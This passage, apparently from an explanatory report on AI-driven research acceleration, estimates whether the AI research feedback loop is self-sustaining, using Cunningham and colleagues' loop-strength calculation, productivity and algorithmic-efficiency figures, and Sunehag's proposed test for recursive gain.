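AI companies have a broader feedback loop than any of these programs, because their models help with many parts of research and each new model can replace the last. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate in September 2026 of whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more outside inputs. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index and left out the slower loops through revenue. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

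(return to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency)

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines people, AIs that do research, and computers for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1.

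The last number, about 6.5, comes from comparing models' index scores with the logarithm of their training compute. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so gaining one point requires a rise of about 15 per cent.

The loop can therefore sustain itself if one more point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent, because the extra effort eventually makes algorithms 15 per cent more efficient, which adds another point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

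To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and engineers at Anthropic more recently estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold rise.

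Multiplying the three numbers gives a loop strength of about 0.56. A 1 per cent improvement in efficiency would lead to a further 0.56 per cent, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. Feedback of this strength can more than double the progress that outside inputs bring, but it can't by itself keep progress accelerating. At a strength of 0.9 the total would be 10 per cent, and at 1 it would have no limit.

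In the basic equation, a loop strength of 0.56 gives an r of about 0.8 if λ and β are both 0.5, which fits a return to research of 1. Growth with fixed inputs would then slow down slightly.

### How firm the two percentages are

The 15 per cent threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of this rate that range widely, partly because some cover only pretraining and others cover the whole process of building a model. The table keeps their other assumptions the same.

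| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a rise of 9 per cent a point would be enough. That doesn't make an explosion likely, because research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. Their calculation leaves out inference for research, even though its share of OpenAI's research compute grew 100-fold in six months. If such inference made up 5 per cent of research spending and grew at that pace for a year, total research effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold, raising the threshold from 15 to 21 per cent.

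The figure of 6.5 points has another weakness. It comes from data on training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. But they cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. They give an extreme example, in which T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and capability is

min(A, T) × T

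If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until there is more compute. Automated research would then soon stall on a fixed set of computers. But the pattern might also arise because researchers look for algorithms that suit the compute they expect to have. In that case, they could look for different ones if compute stopped growing.

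The 9 per cent estimate is weaker still, because it rests on what engineers say about their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only about 2 to 4 per cent a point. The calculation also combines the engineers' estimate from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview with the 16 points for a different model, Opus 4.8. And research doesn't speed up by the same factor as the engineers do, because it also needs computers for experiments.

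However, the gain of 9 per cent a point is an average over more than a year, and the current gain could be higher. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the gain would have risen from 6 per cent a point to 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect of each point is increasing, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Self-sustaining acceleration in the near future is therefore still possible under their model.

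We can also estimate the same quantity from spending. By the conversion described earlier, one more point is equivalent to at most about 35 per cent more compute for running the old model. If a company minimizes its costs, the effect on its research also depends on the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers. Even at the 35 per cent limit, that share would have to be about half for one point to raise research effort by 15 per cent.

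The actual share is probably much smaller. In the earlier illustration, agents used by OpenAI's researchers accounted for 2 to 6 per cent of its R&D compute. At 6 per cent, one more percentage point would raise research effort by less than 2 per cent. The gap between 2 and 9 per cent may mean that engineers overestimate how much AI helps them. It could also mean that companies would gain from spending much more on AI researchers, or that a better model can do work that an older one can't, however many copies are run.

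Better data would narrow this range. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomized trials that measure how much researchers gain from a more capable model, and others that give research teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would also help show how easily labour and compute can replace each other, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle.

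### Why AI's share of the research proves little

AI companies publish other signs that AI is doing more of their research. The Anthropic figures in this table are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues collected all of them from published sources.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic engineers' estimate of their productivity with Claude | about 4 times as high |
| Lines of code that each Anthropic engineer adds to the company's software per day | about 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
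| Research decisions on which Claude did better than human researchers | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 |

Counting lines of code can overstate progress, since AI may write longer programs or make changes that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. The comparison of research decisions is a more relevant measure, but it covers only part of a researcher's job. On tests of AI research, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but the models still fail most complex debugging problems.

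Even a perfect measure of AI's share of research wouldn't show that returns are rising. Suppose a company's researchers do 100 units of work a month and make ten improvements. A year later they still do 100 units, and AI does another 100, so AI's share has gone from zero to half. If each improvement now takes twice as much work, the company still makes ten a month.

Progress can also speed up for a while even though each improvement takes more computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) separates the human work in an improvement from the machine work. If the two can happen at the same time, the one that takes longer determines how long the improvement takes. Improvements can therefore come faster while the machine work grows, as long as the human work takes longer and is speeding up.

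| Generation | Researcher hours per improvement | Chip hours per improvement | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 | 5 million | 20 |
| Second | 8,000 | 8 million | 8 |
| Third | 2,000 | 16 million | 16 |

AI does more of the work in each generation. Progress speeds up at first because people were the bottleneck, then slows as chips become the constraint. Each improvement takes more computation than the last. Someone who saw only the first two generations might conclude that an explosion had begun.

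A growing supply of inputs can hide falling returns for longer. Sunehag reports that developers and coding agents made 7.38 billion commits, or recorded changes to code, on GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Companies train models partly on such code, so the growing supply can help make up for the larger amount that each improvement may need. If the supply stopped growing, the falling returns would become easier to see.

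The benefit of extra AI researchers also grows more slowly than their number. Sunehag cites Ord's estimate, based on OpenAI's published results for teams of agents on a test called SEC-Bench Pro. By this estimate, four agents needed about twice as many tokens (pieces of text) in total as one agent to reach the same score, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If all the agents write at the same speed and work in parallel, four finish in half the time one agent takes, and sixteen in a quarter.

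In Jones's growth model, this would make λ equal to 0.5, because four times as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. With compute fixed, software improvement would then be explosive only if β were below 0.5. One test is a weak basis for a general value of λ, and AI research may be easier or harder to divide among agents than the tested task.

### Recursive gain as a test

Sunehag proposed a more direct test in October 2026. A round of improvement shows positive recursive gain if the current system helps produce its successor, and the successor then makes either a comparable improvement of its own with less work or a larger one with the same resources. Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from one generation to the next.

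Let w(n, q) be the least work that version n needs to produce an improvement of size q over itself. For the next version to show a gain at the same size of improvement, the requirement is

w(n + 1, q) < w(n, q)

Each improvement should be measured against the system that produced it. If version 2 reaches a fixed test score with less work than version 1, it may only have started closer to that score, and the next improvement could still be harder.

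Under the basic equation, the computation needed to raise capability by 10 per cent is proportional to I^(1−r). If "comparable" means an equal percentage gain, a system passes the test exactly when r is above one. With r = 2, each doubling of capability halves the computation needed for the next 10 per cent gain.

If "comparable" instead means an equal absolute gain, such as another 100 jobs a day, the computation is proportional to I^(−r), which falls as I increases whenever r is above zero. A machine with r = 0.5 would then pass the test even though its percentage growth rate was falling. A test for an explosion therefore has to compare percentage gains.

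The self-optimizing compiler fails in either case. Its second pass runs faster than the first but finds only a 3 per cent improvement, and it can't find another 20 per cent improvement however much computation it uses.

The Darwin Gödel Machine probably meets the first condition, since the agents wrote their own changes and did better than an unchanging improver. It is less clear whether it meets the second, because Zhang and colleagues measured how good the agents became, not how much computation each further gain required. A proper test would give the starting agent and a later one equal computation and compare how much each improves itself. It would also have to account for the difficulty of the remaining tasks. An agent that already solves half of SWE-bench has mostly harder problems left, so another five points may be a bigger achievement for it than for the starting agent.

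Passing the test once is weak evidence of how long improvement will continue. If an improvement of a given size first takes 1,000 steps, the work can fall at most 999 times before it reaches a single step. After that, recursive gain has to come from larger improvements. Sunehag proves that a simple search program can show recursive gain over several rounds. As the program looks for words in an unsorted list, it sorts them into groups and keeps the groups, so later searches take less work. The groups serve as an index, which helps the program only with this task.

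An AI company could run a version of the test by asking each successive model to make its own training 10 per cent more efficient, and recording the staff time and computation this took. If staff time fell but computation rose, AI would be replacing researchers without making improvement easier for machines. If computation also fell from one model to the next, that would be much better evidence that r is above one than any rise in the share of code or research that AI produces.
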